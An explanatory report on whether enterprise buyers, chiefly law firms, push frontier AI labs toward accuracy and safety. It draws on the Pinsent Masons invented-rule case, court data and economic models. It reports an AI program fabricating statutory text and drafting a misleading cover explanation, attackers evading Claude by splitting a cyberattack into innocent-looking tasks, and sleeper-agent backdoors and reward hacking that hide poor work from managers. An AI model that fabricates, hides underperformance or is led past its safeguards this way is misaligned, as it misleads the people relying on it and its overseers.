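# How enterprise customers influence the accuracy and safety priorities of frontier AI developers

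## What enterprise buyers want from AI models, and the chain between them and the developer

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. They sell chatbots to the public and models to enterprise buyers, meaning organisations that pay for AI for their staff or their products. These buyers include law firms, banks and hospitals, which can lose a client or be sued over a wrong answer. Some observers expect money from such customers to push the labs toward more accurate and safer models. Others think the pressure weakens before it reaches the labs, or pushes them toward the wrong priorities. Lawyers are a useful test case because they have strong reasons to want correct output and because courts publish some of their failures.

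### From the lab to the law firm's client

The lab trains a model and usually charges businesses by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Its income from them therefore rises and falls with use, and the industry calls this consumption-based revenue. A customer can buy access from the lab itself or through a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. The platform hosts the model, bills the customer and shares the proceeds with the lab. Google both trains models and rents out computing. Staff at a cloud platform will notice an outage within minutes, but they have no particular way of noticing that a model has invented a court case.

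The next link in the chain is the application vendor, a company that builds a product on a lab's model and sells it to end customers. In law, the dominant startups are Harvey and Legora. OpenAI was one of Harvey's original backers, and Harvey first built its product on OpenAI's GPT models, according to Joanna Goodman's June 2026 survey of the legal AI market for the *Law Society Gazette*. The vendor pays for tokens and typically charges the law firm a subscription, so it bears the risk that heavy use will cost more than planned. Michael Kennedy, head of research and development at the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, told Goodman that firms that build their own tools have to cover token costs themselves, and that those costs keep rising. A vendor's engineers learn about errors from their own testing and from customer reports.

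The law firm pays the vendor and bills its client for legal work. Its lawyers are the first people in the chain who are well placed to spot a wrong answer, because they know the matter and can open the source. If they miss the error, the opposing side or the judge may catch it. The client, whose fees pay for everything further up the chain, often learns last. In work that never reaches a court, an error may go unnoticed for years. Alex Smith of iManage, which sells document management software to law firms, told Goodman that an opponent in litigation has every reason to hunt for a false citation, while a mistake in a contract stays hidden until something goes wrong and the parties need to rely on the text.

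Every use of the model sends money up the chain, but people near the bottom learn of errors first, and those above them find out only if someone passes the news on.

Some law firms deal directly with AI developers. Freshfields, for example, has partnerships with Anthropic and Google. Anthropic sells a product called Claude for Legal, and OpenAI has hired a co-founder of the contracting company Ironclad to lead its legal products. Kennedy still sees value in specialist vendors, because a firm would have to adapt the labs' products to its work and its rules on where data may be stored. Addleshaw Goddard runs an in-house model alongside Legora. In such an arrangement, a lawyer who gets a bad answer may not know whether the firm's software, the vendor's software or the underlying model caused it.

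### How a model invents a rule

A hallucination is output that a model states as fact but that is false or invented. Language models hallucinate because they write by predicting what text is likely to come next, based on patterns in their training data. A model can usually reproduce a famous statute that appears many times in that data, but when the data contain little about an obscure rule, it is still likely to produce equally fluent text that reads like a rule. The problem extends well beyond law. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025 alone.

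The English High Court case *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026) is unusually instructive because the judge obtained the full transcript of a lawyer's exchanges with an AI program. Pinsent Masons, a large commercial law firm, had applied for a block transfer order, a routine order that moves an insolvency practitioner's cases to a successor in one step. The draft order also granted the departing practitioner "release", or freedom from liability for past work. On 20 March, the judge asked what power the court had to do this in a liquidation. The judge later explained that it is doubtful whether the court has that power.

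A junior associate put the question to an AI program the firm was piloting. Its first suggestions included Rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which is actually about inspecting court files. When the associate asked about Rule 12.37, the program replied that paragraph (5) expressly provided for release. The real paragraph (5) covers who may apply. The associate then asked for the exact wording, and the program generated convincing statutory text with two lettered parts. It added that the wording might be inexact and that the associate should check it on the government's legislation website before relying on it in court.

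The associate seems never to have checked. A senior associate and a partner, neither of whom knew AI was involved, approved a letter to the court containing the invented text. On 30 March, just before sending it, the associate asked the program for the wording once more. The program tried and failed to look up the rule, and its output again included advice to verify. Its next answer attributed the quotation to the associate's own earlier message, although the program had generated the words. The associate removed the quotation marks, left everything else that made the passage look like a quotation, and sent the letter nine minutes after the last warning.

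The judge looked up the rule, could not find the quoted words anywhere in the Insolvency Rules, and asked for an explanation. This time the associate pasted all of Rule 12.37 into the program, and its output was correct: the quoted wording did not exist, and the honest course was to admit that. The associate instead asked for a draft that would account for the earlier reference, and the program wrote one. The resulting second letter described the quotation as a "summary conclusion" drawn from several provisions. The judge could not accept this and called the lawyers to a hearing.

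By then Pinsent Masons had reported itself to the Solicitors Regulation Authority and had agreed to meet its former clients' extra costs, including the cost of instructing new solicitors. The judge publicly admonished the firm and the two supervisors, and decided that contempt proceedings against the associate would be disproportionate. The judge's findings were not final. Nobody cross-examined the witnesses, and the associate gave no statement. The judgment names the firm, the partner and the senior associate, but not the AI program or the lab behind it, so readers cannot tell from it whose model produced the invented rule.

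The program failed when it worked from memory and succeeded once it had the text. Source retrieval normally supplies the text, so the model does not need to reconstruct it. Software turns the lawyer's question into a search, fetches passages from a database of cases and statutes, and adds them to the model's input with an instruction to answer from them and link to them.

Errors still get through. The search may miss the leading case, or return one that a higher court has since overturned. The model may misdescribe a real passage. When a search returns nothing, as happened at Pinsent Masons, the model may answer from memory. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research that put hallucination rates for retrieval-based legal tools at 17% to 33%. Smith adds that a lawyer reading a retrieved answer cannot see what the search left out. Addleshaw Goddard has taken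 a blunter approach with its in-house model, which isn't connected to the big legal databases. According to Kennedy, the model responds to legal questions by saying it has no access to that information and directing the user to the firm's research page.

Retrieval mostly removes the crudest kind of mistake. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts legal AI errors by what will catch them. A database lookup catches a case that does not exist. Careful reading catches a real case cited for a point it does not make, and a citator (a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision) catches one that is no longer good law. A needless concession that hurts the client may get past everyone except a lawyer who knows the client and the case. Hicks cites research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes made such concessions. The last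 three kinds of error look like ordinary legal writing. Greg Dickason, chief technology officer of LexisNexis, says a partly correct answer is probably more dangerous than a wrong one. He was speaking in Economist Enterprise's *The burden of proof*, an advertisement feature for LexisNexis, which sells tools for this problem, but his observation fits Hicks's account.

### Why lawyers are exacting buyers

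A lawyer who files an invented citation answers for it personally. The first prominent example was *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023, in which a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, which explained how lawyers' existing duties of competence, confidentiality, candour to the court and supervision apply to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers must understand the limits of the tools they use and verify the output, to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. They also need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its inputs. The opinion is advisory, but the state authorities that discipline lawyers enforce rules based on the ABA model code it interprets.

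The English equivalent is firmer. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), two senior judges in the High Court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources before using them, and that the duty extends to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. They compared it to a lawyer's responsibility for a trainee's work. Penalties range from public criticism and costs orders to referral to a regulator and contempt proceedings, which carry up to two years in prison. The judges warned that public criticism alone will rarely be enough. They also told managing partners and heads of chambers to take practical measures, and said that courts would ask in future whether they had done so. The accuracy of AI output therefore concerns the people who run a firm and sign its software contracts, as well as the lawyers who use it.

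Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the best-known record of what happens when checks fail. His database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out mere allegations, apart from a few decisions he chose to include. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Goodman reports 1,598 as of 9 June 2026, including 1,115 from the United States and 59 from the United Kingdom. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

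The running total has recently grown more slowly. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and largely credits better models and tools for the decline. That may be right, though the latest figures could still rise as courts rule on older filings and Charlotin finds the rulings. The improvement also hasn't been steady from one model to the next. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models and found that early gains did not persist through GPT-5.1.

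Most of these cases do not involve enterprise buyers. Hicks notes that the majority concern people representing themselves, and that a little over 800 involve licensed lawyers. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a news agency report in Digital Journal, adds that those caught had most often used chatbots. A falling count is therefore better evidence about general chatbots than about the products that large firms buy. Fewer than one in five American cases in 2025 led to a monetary sanction. Langham (2026), writing for the Maryland State Bar Association, counts 97 such sanctions in 524 cases, along with 59 disciplinary referrals. Firms still have reputations to protect, and most of the damage to Pinsent Masons came from publicity.

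Lawyers have to check each citation however good the tool's record is, so they gain more from output they can trace to its source in seconds than from a small improvement in accuracy that they cannot see. Dickason says that checking has to be robust but also easy. Law firm managers in the same advertisement feature ask for answers grounded in current law and in documents that the firm has approved.

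The duty to check may also shield developers. When a court treats an invented citation as a lawyer's failure to verify, the lawyer bears the penalty, and the vendor and the lab are unaffected unless the firm raises the matter with them. Goodman blamed the Pinsent Masons episode on governance rather than the technology. Judge Mullen reasoned similarly, but also recorded that the program's statements about the law were plainly wrong or extremely misleading on many occasions. A firm that accepts this view will focus on training and supervision, and may never complain to its supplier.

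### Four things that "safe" can mean

Buyers and sellers of legal AI use words like "safe" and "trustworthy" for several demands. One is accuracy, which is how often a model's statements and citations are correct and its citations support the claims they are cited for. An accurate tool would have either quoted Rule 12.37(5) correctly or not quoted it at all.

Accountability means that an identifiable party must explain an error and bear its cost. Pinsent Masons had to produce sworn statements and 59 pages of transcripts, and it paid its former clients' extra costs. It could not have passed the responsibility to a machine, because solicitors remain accountable under their code for work that others do on their behalf. A buyer can get accountability without accuracy, for instance from a vendor that makes frequent mistakes but compensates for each one. A buyer can also get a very reliable tool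 whose maker accepts no liability for its rare failures.

Product safety means protecting the buyer and its clients from harm caused by the model's errors, leaks or unwanted actions. It overlaps with accuracy, but a leak of confidential information can harm a client even when the model's answer is correct. In the *Munir* ruling, which Slaughter and May's *first court case win for ai powered law firm* summarises, an English tribunal warned lawyers against uploading confidential documents to open AI tools and said that such uploads should be reported to the data protection regulator.

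Catastrophic-risk safety means protecting the public from very large harms, such as those caused by AI that helps people make weapons or escapes human control. It differs from the other three in who is harmed. A false citation or a leaked file hurts the law firm itself, so the firm has its own reasons to spend money on preventing them. A catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the firm's contract with its vendor, which economists call an externality. One firm's choice of vendor would barely change the risk, and its trials of a drafting tool would not measure it. The firm's partners may care a good deal about the danger as citizens, but no professional rule or financial interest requires them to raise it with a vendor.

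### Leaving and complaining

In the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways dissatisfied customers can respond, which he called exit and voice. Customers who exit stop buying, which reduces the seller's revenue but doesn't explain what went wrong. Customers who use voice complain to someone who can fix the problem, though the seller can ignore them. Hirschman argued that exit can weaken voice. One of his examples is the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. The customers who cared most about quality had switched to trucks, so the railway lost its most forceful critics, and public funds cushioned the loss of revenue.

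In legal AI, both responses go through the vendor. A firm that cancels one product and buys another punishes the first vendor, but the lab may lose nothing if both products run on its model. Firms normally complain to the vendor too, and the vendor decides whether to patch its own software, switch to another lab's model or pass the complaint on. The vendor is itself a customer of the lab, often a much larger one than any single law firm, so its threat to leave may carry more weight. Whether it uses that threat on its customers' behalf depends on how much the errors they encounter cost it.

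People who expect customers to improve frontier models disagree with those who do not on four questions. The first is whether a law firm's complaint reaches the people who train the model. The second is whether buyers' accuracy tests change what the labs train for. The third is whether a buyer can impose costs on a developer by leaving, through a contract or in court. The fourth is whether the safety that buyers ask for covers the public or only themselves and their clients.

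## The case that customers push developers toward accuracy and safety

The best-known advocates of this view are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and president. They and five colleagues left OpenAI to found the company, in part because they thought OpenAI was putting commercial products ahead of safety. In *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, a *Fortune* profile by Kahn (2025), Dario Amodei admits that the founders had no idea at first how they would make money. They soon found what he calls "synergies" between their safety work and models that companies would buy. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn.

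The argument is that businesses lose money when a model makes an error or leaks a secret, or when an outsider manipulates it, so they prefer more reliable models. The labs that train those models then earn more, and rival labs copy whatever won the customers. Everyone else is supposed to benefit too, because the research that makes models dependable for business use should also help keep much more powerful models under control.

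### From costly errors to sales

The Pinsent Masons case supports the first step, at least for law firms whose mistakes are discovered. Businesses also worry about manipulation, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page. A model that reads the text on a company's behalf may obey those instructions.

Anthropic's leaders have long reported that customers ask for protection from such failures. Dario Amodei said in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that early business customers cared whether a model would act unpredictably or make up facts. In a February talk, Stanford eCorner's *‘Helpful, Honest, Harmless’ AI* (2024), Daniela Amodei said that the most common request about model quality was to bring hallucination down to zero. She named insurance, health care and legal services as industries that value reliability.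 She had been surprised to find large companies in such industries among the earliest users of Claude, Anthropic's model, because they do not usually rush to adopt new technology.

She made the argument again in a 2026 interview at Stanford's business school (McDowell, 2026). She said that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, that businesses avoid risk, and that none of them asks for a Claude that hallucinates more. In her view, until recently it was "really good for business to be safe."

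Her brother thinks business customers also give a lab better incentives than consumers do. Consumer companies tend to earn money by selling attention to advertisers, so they gain by making their products addictive. He told Kahn that this leads to low-quality generated content and chatbots that pose as girlfriends. A law firm that pays for finished work has no reason to want its staff addicted to a chatbot.

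Some buyers back up parts of this account. Nick Johnston, who leads technology partnerships at the software company Salesforce, told Kahn that its customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it toward Anthropic because they considered Claude more secure. Don Permezel of nCino, which makes software for banks, said in *Your partner in safer, more responsible AI*, an Anthropic sales document from the period of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 model), that one of nCino's first questions to AI providers was about their trust and security policies, and that Anthropic seemed to be ahead. Kahn adds that most businesses would pay extra for even a slight gain in accuracy on essential tasks. In 2025 Anthropic was earning slightly more than OpenAI from selling businesses direct access to its models, although its rivals charged considerably less.

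It is hard to tell how much of that money customers spent for reliability. Kahn attributes Claude's success largely to its performance on work such as coding. The design software company Figma chose Claude for an app-building tool because the quality of its code stood out, and Microsoft switched to it for some spreadsheet and presentation work. Rob Thomas of IBM wanted Claude in a coding product but said that building on Claude alone would probably have led to the wrong price.

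Kate Jensen, who heads Anthropic's operation in the Americas, treats reliability and performance as nearly the same thing, since customers want to know whether the model does what they asked. She is probably right about accuracy, because a legal research tool that invents cases does its job badly. But the same reasoning doesn't apply to resistance to misuse, because a law firm would get equally good answers from a model that also helped strangers write malware.

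### How the race to the top works

In a race to the bottom, each lab cuts back on safety for fear that a less careful competitor will release first. Dario Amodei wants to start the opposite, which he calls a race to the top, where one lab publicly adopts a good practice and the others match it to avoid looking irresponsible. He said in a July 2025 podcast interview that Anthropic shares safety research openly to encourage this copying (Fortune, 2025).

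Amodei's main example in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Anthropic funded this work for years without a commercial use for it. The work attracted researchers, and Amodei encouraged new recruits to tell the labs they had turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other labs then set up interpretability teams. Anthropic lost an advantage and had to find something else to lead on, which Amodei considers good for the industry.

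He gave another example at the Council on Foreign Relations. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, a commitment to add stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, and other labs followed within months.

Neither example begins with a customer. Labs copied interpretability research to help their recruitment and reputation, and Anthropic had no interpretability product to sell. Customers could speed up the race, since a lab that ignored a popular safeguard would lose contracts as well as recruits. Labs do compete for one another's customers. Kahn reports that OpenAI was said to be working on a competitor to Claude for Financial Services, and that its newest coding product had narrowly beaten some Claude models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. But these are cases of labs copying a product and a skill, and they are little evidence of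 whether labs also copy safeguards to win customers. A lab that mainly fears looking irresponsible may also adopt only the safeguards that outsiders can see, since publishing a policy is easier than doing the testing it requires.

### Research that serves both buyers and the public

In its sales document, Anthropic uses research on catastrophic risks to argue that businesses should buy Claude. Its researchers showed that a model can be a "sleeper agent", behaving normally until a particular phrase triggers hidden instructions. People who worry about losing control of AI fear that such a model would pass its safety tests, while Anthropic warns its business readers about data breaches and sabotage. It also describes reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well on a measure without doing the intended work, and suggests that such a model might hide poor performance from a company's managers.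 The benefits it offers are "fewer PR crises, less downtime, and lower chances of regulatory fines."

Safety and customer demand overlap most clearly on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its restrictions. Anthropic uses separate AI models, called constitutional classifiers, to screen what users type and what Claude writes. They can block a request for help with a biological weapon, for example. According to Kahn, many business customers also see resistance to jailbreaks as a selling point, since a jailbroken model might reveal company secrets.

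Dario Amodei thinks that learning to steer today's models precisely is good practice for controlling far more autonomous ones. Correcting one habit often disturbs another. He told Fridman that when developers crudely penalised models for long answers, the models started leaving out parts of the code that users wanted. Labs face a more serious version of this when they want a model to refuse to help someone spread smallpox but still help a student with a virology class. Amodei may be right about the value of this practice, but a method that reduces wordiness could fail on a model that can hide what it is doing.

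Daniela Amodei now sees a limit to the overlap. She told the Stanford audience that a tension had emerged over time, because models were improving faster than developers could understand the risks. Anthropic had held back its Mythos models from general release because attackers could use them to break into computer systems. Customers agreed that defence mattered but still wanted access. She said releasing the models before the necessary software fixes were in place would be irresponsible, and she cited the company's mission to justify going against customers' wishes.

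### Supporters who do not run a lab

Ben Thompson, a technology business analyst, sees a different commercial benefit in safety, which is that it helps Anthropic attract talent. In Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, he argues that the company has "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business." It offers researchers the chance to build an extremely powerful machine and to think of themselves as the people responsible enough to do it. In his account, ChatGPT turned OpenAI from a research lab into a consumer company, which led to years of internal conflict, and OpenAI lost a great deal of talent to Anthropic. Safety could therefore raise revenue by attracting people who build better models, even if no customer paid for safety itself.

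Thompson's analysis supports the Amodeis' argument, but he is uneasy about it. He notices that Anthropic's safety decisions keep turning out to be good for its business, and writes, "I respect this alignment, and I fear it." He compares the company to Apple, which presents self-serving decisions as good for users and is often right. He is much less comfortable with that kind of confidence in a company trying to build superintelligence.

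One of Thompson's examples also shows that a safety measure can annoy buyers. When Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, it announced that it would keep all usage data for 30 days to help prevent jailbreaks. This applied even to enterprise customers who previously had zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer stores nothing after processing a request. Law firms have reason to dislike the change because they owe their clients confidentiality. Thompson suspected that if few customers left, Anthropic would eventually train on the data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions the retention terms among several possible reasons for the company's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026. Others include disappointing models and stronger competition, so the policy's effect on growth is unclear.

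Other supporters argue that AI safety work should be done for profit. Most safety organisations are charities that depend on a few funders, and they can suffer badly when one disappears, as the FTX Future Fund did in 2022. A company that sells testing or monitoring tools quickly learns whether anyone wants them, and its profits can fund more work. The model is cybersecurity, which became a large industry as breaches grew more expensive. If AI errors become similarly expensive, law firms and banks could fund safety research that no charity could afford.

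Critics argue that customers pay to solve their own problems, and that founders can find a good excuse for each small step away from the original mission. Supporters often point to companies that acted only after they got into trouble. xAI, for instance, restricted image generation by its Grok chatbot after California's attorney general began investigating sexualised images of real people. This supports the claim that companies respond to pressure, but here the pressure came from a public official rather than customers.

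### What Thomson Reuters sells as "fiduciary-grade"

Application vendors make much the same pitch to lawyers. In May, Thomson Reuters (2026), which owns the legal database Westlaw, announced a connection between Claude and its own legal assistant, CoCounsel Legal. The company promised "fiduciary-grade AI", defined as "our standard for accuracy, accountability and trust." A fiduciary is someone legally required to put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client. Thomson Reuters was rebuilding CoCounsel with Anthropic's software for agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks over many steps. A law firm that pays for this standard is therefore probably paying Anthropic indirectly.

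Some of what Thomson Reuters offers is easy to check. CoCounsel uses 1.9 billion documents from Westlaw and Practical Law, a legal guidance service, and 1.4 billion signals from its citator, KeyCite. A lawyer can trace any source in one click. The company also says it does not use customer data to train other companies' models. But in its announcement, it gives no error rate, names no outside body that certifies the standard, and does not promise to pay for mistakes. Buyers would have to look for those in the contract or run their own tests.

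Thomson Reuters also has a reason to stress the shortcomings of ordinary AI. It describes a widening gap between convenient general-purpose systems and more verifiable professional ones, and its product is worth more while that gap lasts. Its marketing is decent evidence that lawyers will pay for accuracy, but much of the product's accuracy comes from Thomson Reuters' own documents and editors. Anthropic could earn its share of the fee without making Claude more accurate.

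### An argument from people who sell AI

Most people who make this case have something to gain from it. The Amodeis sell Claude, and Thomson Reuters sells a product built with Anthropic's software. Fortune reported in 2023 that Johnston's company had invested in Anthropic. Interviewing Dario Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations, Michael Froman said a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing.

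Talking about safety may not help sales. Airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). The historian Richard Popp found that by the 1930s they avoided pictures of mountains, night flights, large bodies of water and maintenance work, all of which might make passengers think of a crash. Corporate buyers may be different, since some, like nCino, ask suppliers about security before they buy.

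The Amodeis have also said things that do not help them sell, which is the best reply to the charge of self-interest. While at OpenAI, Dario Amodei worried that market incentives could undermine safety, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and that its safety work made this harder. Daniela Amodei has acknowledged that customers wanted Mythos sooner than she thought was safe. These admissions make the siblings more credible but also weaken the claim that the market rewards safety.

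Anthropic's legal structure also provides evidence on both sides. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for a planned sale of shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' returns against the interests of people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Daniela Amodei said in 2024 that this status offered some protection from shareholder lawsuits if the company delayed an unsafe model. The company would have little need for that protection if customers always rewarded caution. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would be an odd choice for a company confident that investors see safety as good business.

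The argument is still unproven, but each step can be checked separately. Buyers' losses can guide a lab only if complaints about them reach the people who train the model. Buyers can prefer the more reliable model only if they can tell which one it is, and rivals can copy its reliability only if they can measure it. Both steps depend on buyers' tests and on whether labs train their models to pass them. Revenue follows reliability only if buyers can make a lab lose money for its errors. The final step, from protecting customers to protecting the public, depends on what buyers mean when they ask for safety.

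## The case that customer pressure misses the largest risks or makes them worse

Critics of the Amodeis' argument disagree about how customer pressure affects safety. Some accept that customers push labs toward better products, but think customers pay only to prevent harm to themselves. On this view, a law firm's spending helps reduce invented citations but does almost nothing to prevent engineered pandemics. Others hold that commercial pressure weakens safety because it rewards labs for releasing models early, relaxing restrictions and sounding more certain than they should.

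The two views call for different remedies. If customer pressure only misses the largest risks, governments can leave it alone and write rules for those risks. If it makes them worse, the rules would have to counter pressure from the labs' main source of income.

### Harm that falls on other people

Suppose that criminals have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of using AI to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. A lab could halve the risk with a safeguard that costs $10 million a year. This would reduce the expected damage by $50 million a year, five times the cost of the safeguard.

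A large law firm that would suffer one ten-thousandth of the damage would gain $5,000 a year from the safeguard. If 500 customers of that size each paid the full $5,000, the lab would collect $2.5 million, a quarter of the $10 million it needs. It would probably collect much less, since each firm is protected whether or not it pays.

By comparison, a citation checker that removes a 1 in 20 yearly chance of a $1 million mistake is worth $50,000 a year, and the firm keeps the whole benefit. The firm would therefore pay ten times as much for the checker as for the safeguard, although the safeguard is worth a thousand times as much to society. These numbers are invented, but the same gap between what a customer would pay and what society would gain appears whenever a harm is very large and spread over many people who are not the lab's customers.

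The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review for governments, adds that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are delayed or hard to trace to a source. One of its examples is AI-generated sexual imagery made without the subject's consent. The victim, unlike an enterprise customer, cannot put pressure on the developer by cancelling a contract.

The best reply is that protection for buyers can spill over to everyone else. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, illustrate externalities with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars for a possible brake fault. Bad brakes endanger pedestrians as well as the people in the car. But car buyers want working brakes for their own safety, so pedestrians get some protection without paying for it. Similarly, businesses want models to resist jailbreaks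 because they want to protect their own secrets, and that resistance may also protect the public.

Enterprise customers have no such self-interest in other safeguards. Testing whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon doesn't protect a law firm's files, and nobody at the firm would notice if the lab skipped it.

### Safety work that buyers cannot see

Askell and colleagues list the conditions under which market forces should produce enough safety. The company must know how dangerous its product is, and customers must learn this too, either before they buy or by seeing what goes wrong. Customers must then pay less for the riskier product or refuse to buy it. The company must also expect to stay in business long enough to care about its reputation. Where these conditions fail, liability law can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can set minimum standards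 or force companies to publish what they know.

They argued that AI falls short on most of these counts. Customers cannot judge the safety of a neural network by inspecting it, just as they cannot with aviation software, and developers may not know what their own systems will do. Waiting to see which models fail is a poor plan when the failures cannot be reversed. Liability is limited because a court cannot collect more than a company owns, so a lab has little extra financial reason to prevent a disaster ten times worse than one that would bankrupt it. Regulators may lack the technical knowledge they need, and companies can move to another country.

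In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described what happens when sellers know a product's quality and buyers do not. His example was used cars, some of which are defective "lemons". If half the cars on sale are worth $10,000 and half are worth $4,000, a buyer who cannot tell them apart will offer around $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the proportion of lemons on the market rises and buyers offer even less.

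A lab that tests its models for hidden misbehaviour is in the same position as someone selling a good used car to buyers who can't tell it from a bad one. If the lab's model and a rival's look alike in a month's trial, the buyer has no reason to pay extra for the testing, so the lab must absorb the cost or test less. The problem affects accuracy less because buyers can check for some errors themselves, as a lawyer can by looking up a citation.

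The usual way to avoid buying a lemon is to have an independent mechanic inspect the car. Dario Amodei has proposed a similar check for AI, in which outside evaluators work inside a lab with the same access as an employee. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety researcher who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has explained why outsiders need these evaluators. When Anthropic publicised an AI system's security abilities but didn't release the system to the public, it gave no comparison with existing automated tools and no false-positive rate, which is how often such a tool reports a flaw that isn't there. Keeping the system private also prevented independent experts from checking the claims.

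Even when buyers notice errors, their losses may not give the lab enough reason to act. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which one lab supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use its chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. The lab first chooses how much safety training to do. Each agency then negotiates a fee, decides whether to do more training of its own, and competes for customers.

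The model partly supports the Amodeis. The lab invests in safety even though it bears none of the losses directly, because a safer model earns higher fees. But it pays the full cost of its training and keeps only part of the gain, since its customers bargain for the rest. If agencies pay a flat fee and still do some safety training themselves, the lab invests a fraction φ^(1/(1−ρ)) of the amount that would maximise the whole industry's profit, where φ is the share of the gain that the lab keeps and ρ measures how well its general training carries over to customers' particular tasks. If both are one half, the lab invests a quarter of that amount.

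Tsoy finds that an AI lab invests less in safety when it charges by the token than when it charges a subscription, and labs usually charge businesses by the token. Competition among downstream companies has the opposite effect, generally making them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks, and its main version includes only one lab, so that version cannot show how competition between labs affects safety investment.

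### Whether candour costs a lab money

Customers might learn more if labs reported their own failures, but *AI Safety is a Market Failure*, a commentary from the Indian policy institute Takshashila, argues that the market discourages such reporting. It discusses Anthropic's disclosure that attackers had used Claude to carry out a large cyberattack, getting past its training by splitting the work into small tasks that looked innocent. According to the commentary, a company that reports such misuse risks a lower valuation, more attention from regulators and a damaged reputation, while competitors that keep quiet avoid these risks.

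The commentary gives no example of investors or customers punishing an AI company in this way, and Anthropic's record suggests the opposite. Its chief executive has warned publicly about bioweapons, mass job losses and loss of control over AI, yet Fortune (2026) reported that the company's focus on safety had helped it win large corporate customers. A disclosure can also work as advertising, because it shows buyers that the company looks for misuse and catches it. Khlaaf suspects this, and has said that withholding a system served Anthropic's "safety first" image.

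That reply works best for incidents a lab handled well. A lab that discovered an attack a year late, or found that its staff had ignored a warning, would have much less to advertise. Takshashila also asked whether Anthropic would behave differently as a listed company, and Anthropic has since filed to sell shares to the public.

Takshashila favours an incident database that companies can report to without the threat of penalties. Anthropic has backed compulsory disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that the company supported as part of a push to make developers publish their safety procedures and report critical incidents. Requiring every lab to report would remove the advantage a competitor gains by staying silent. That would largely answer Takshashila's complaint, but the change would come from legislation rather than from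 customers.

### How competition could make models less safe

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), an early paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, concluded that money, scientific interest and prestige could create strong incentives to deploy models "despite high uncertainty" about what the models could do. A model's general performance improves predictably as developers add computing power and data, so a company can estimate both the cost of a bigger model and the likely return. However, the model's specific abilities are much harder to foresee.

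A company could sell a language model for drafting emails without learning that it has unwelcome abilities or biases in other tasks. In one experiment, researchers asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend, a task they chose partly because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. The largest model was right 63% of the time, close to the 66% achieved by COMPAS, an existing risk-scoring algorithm. When the prompt included race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

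The paper also criticized the lack of standards for releasing such models safely. Labs have since written testing policies, so that criticism is dated, but the time pressure remains. In February 2025, senior members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people create bioweapons without the right safeguards. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, the model was days from release, and competitors were rushing out their own models.

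Askell and colleagues explain why a lab might cut corners even if its leaders would rather not. The table shows hypothetical profits for one lab, depending on what it and a rival do.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab is careful** | 10 | 2 |
| **Lab rushes** | 12 | 4 |

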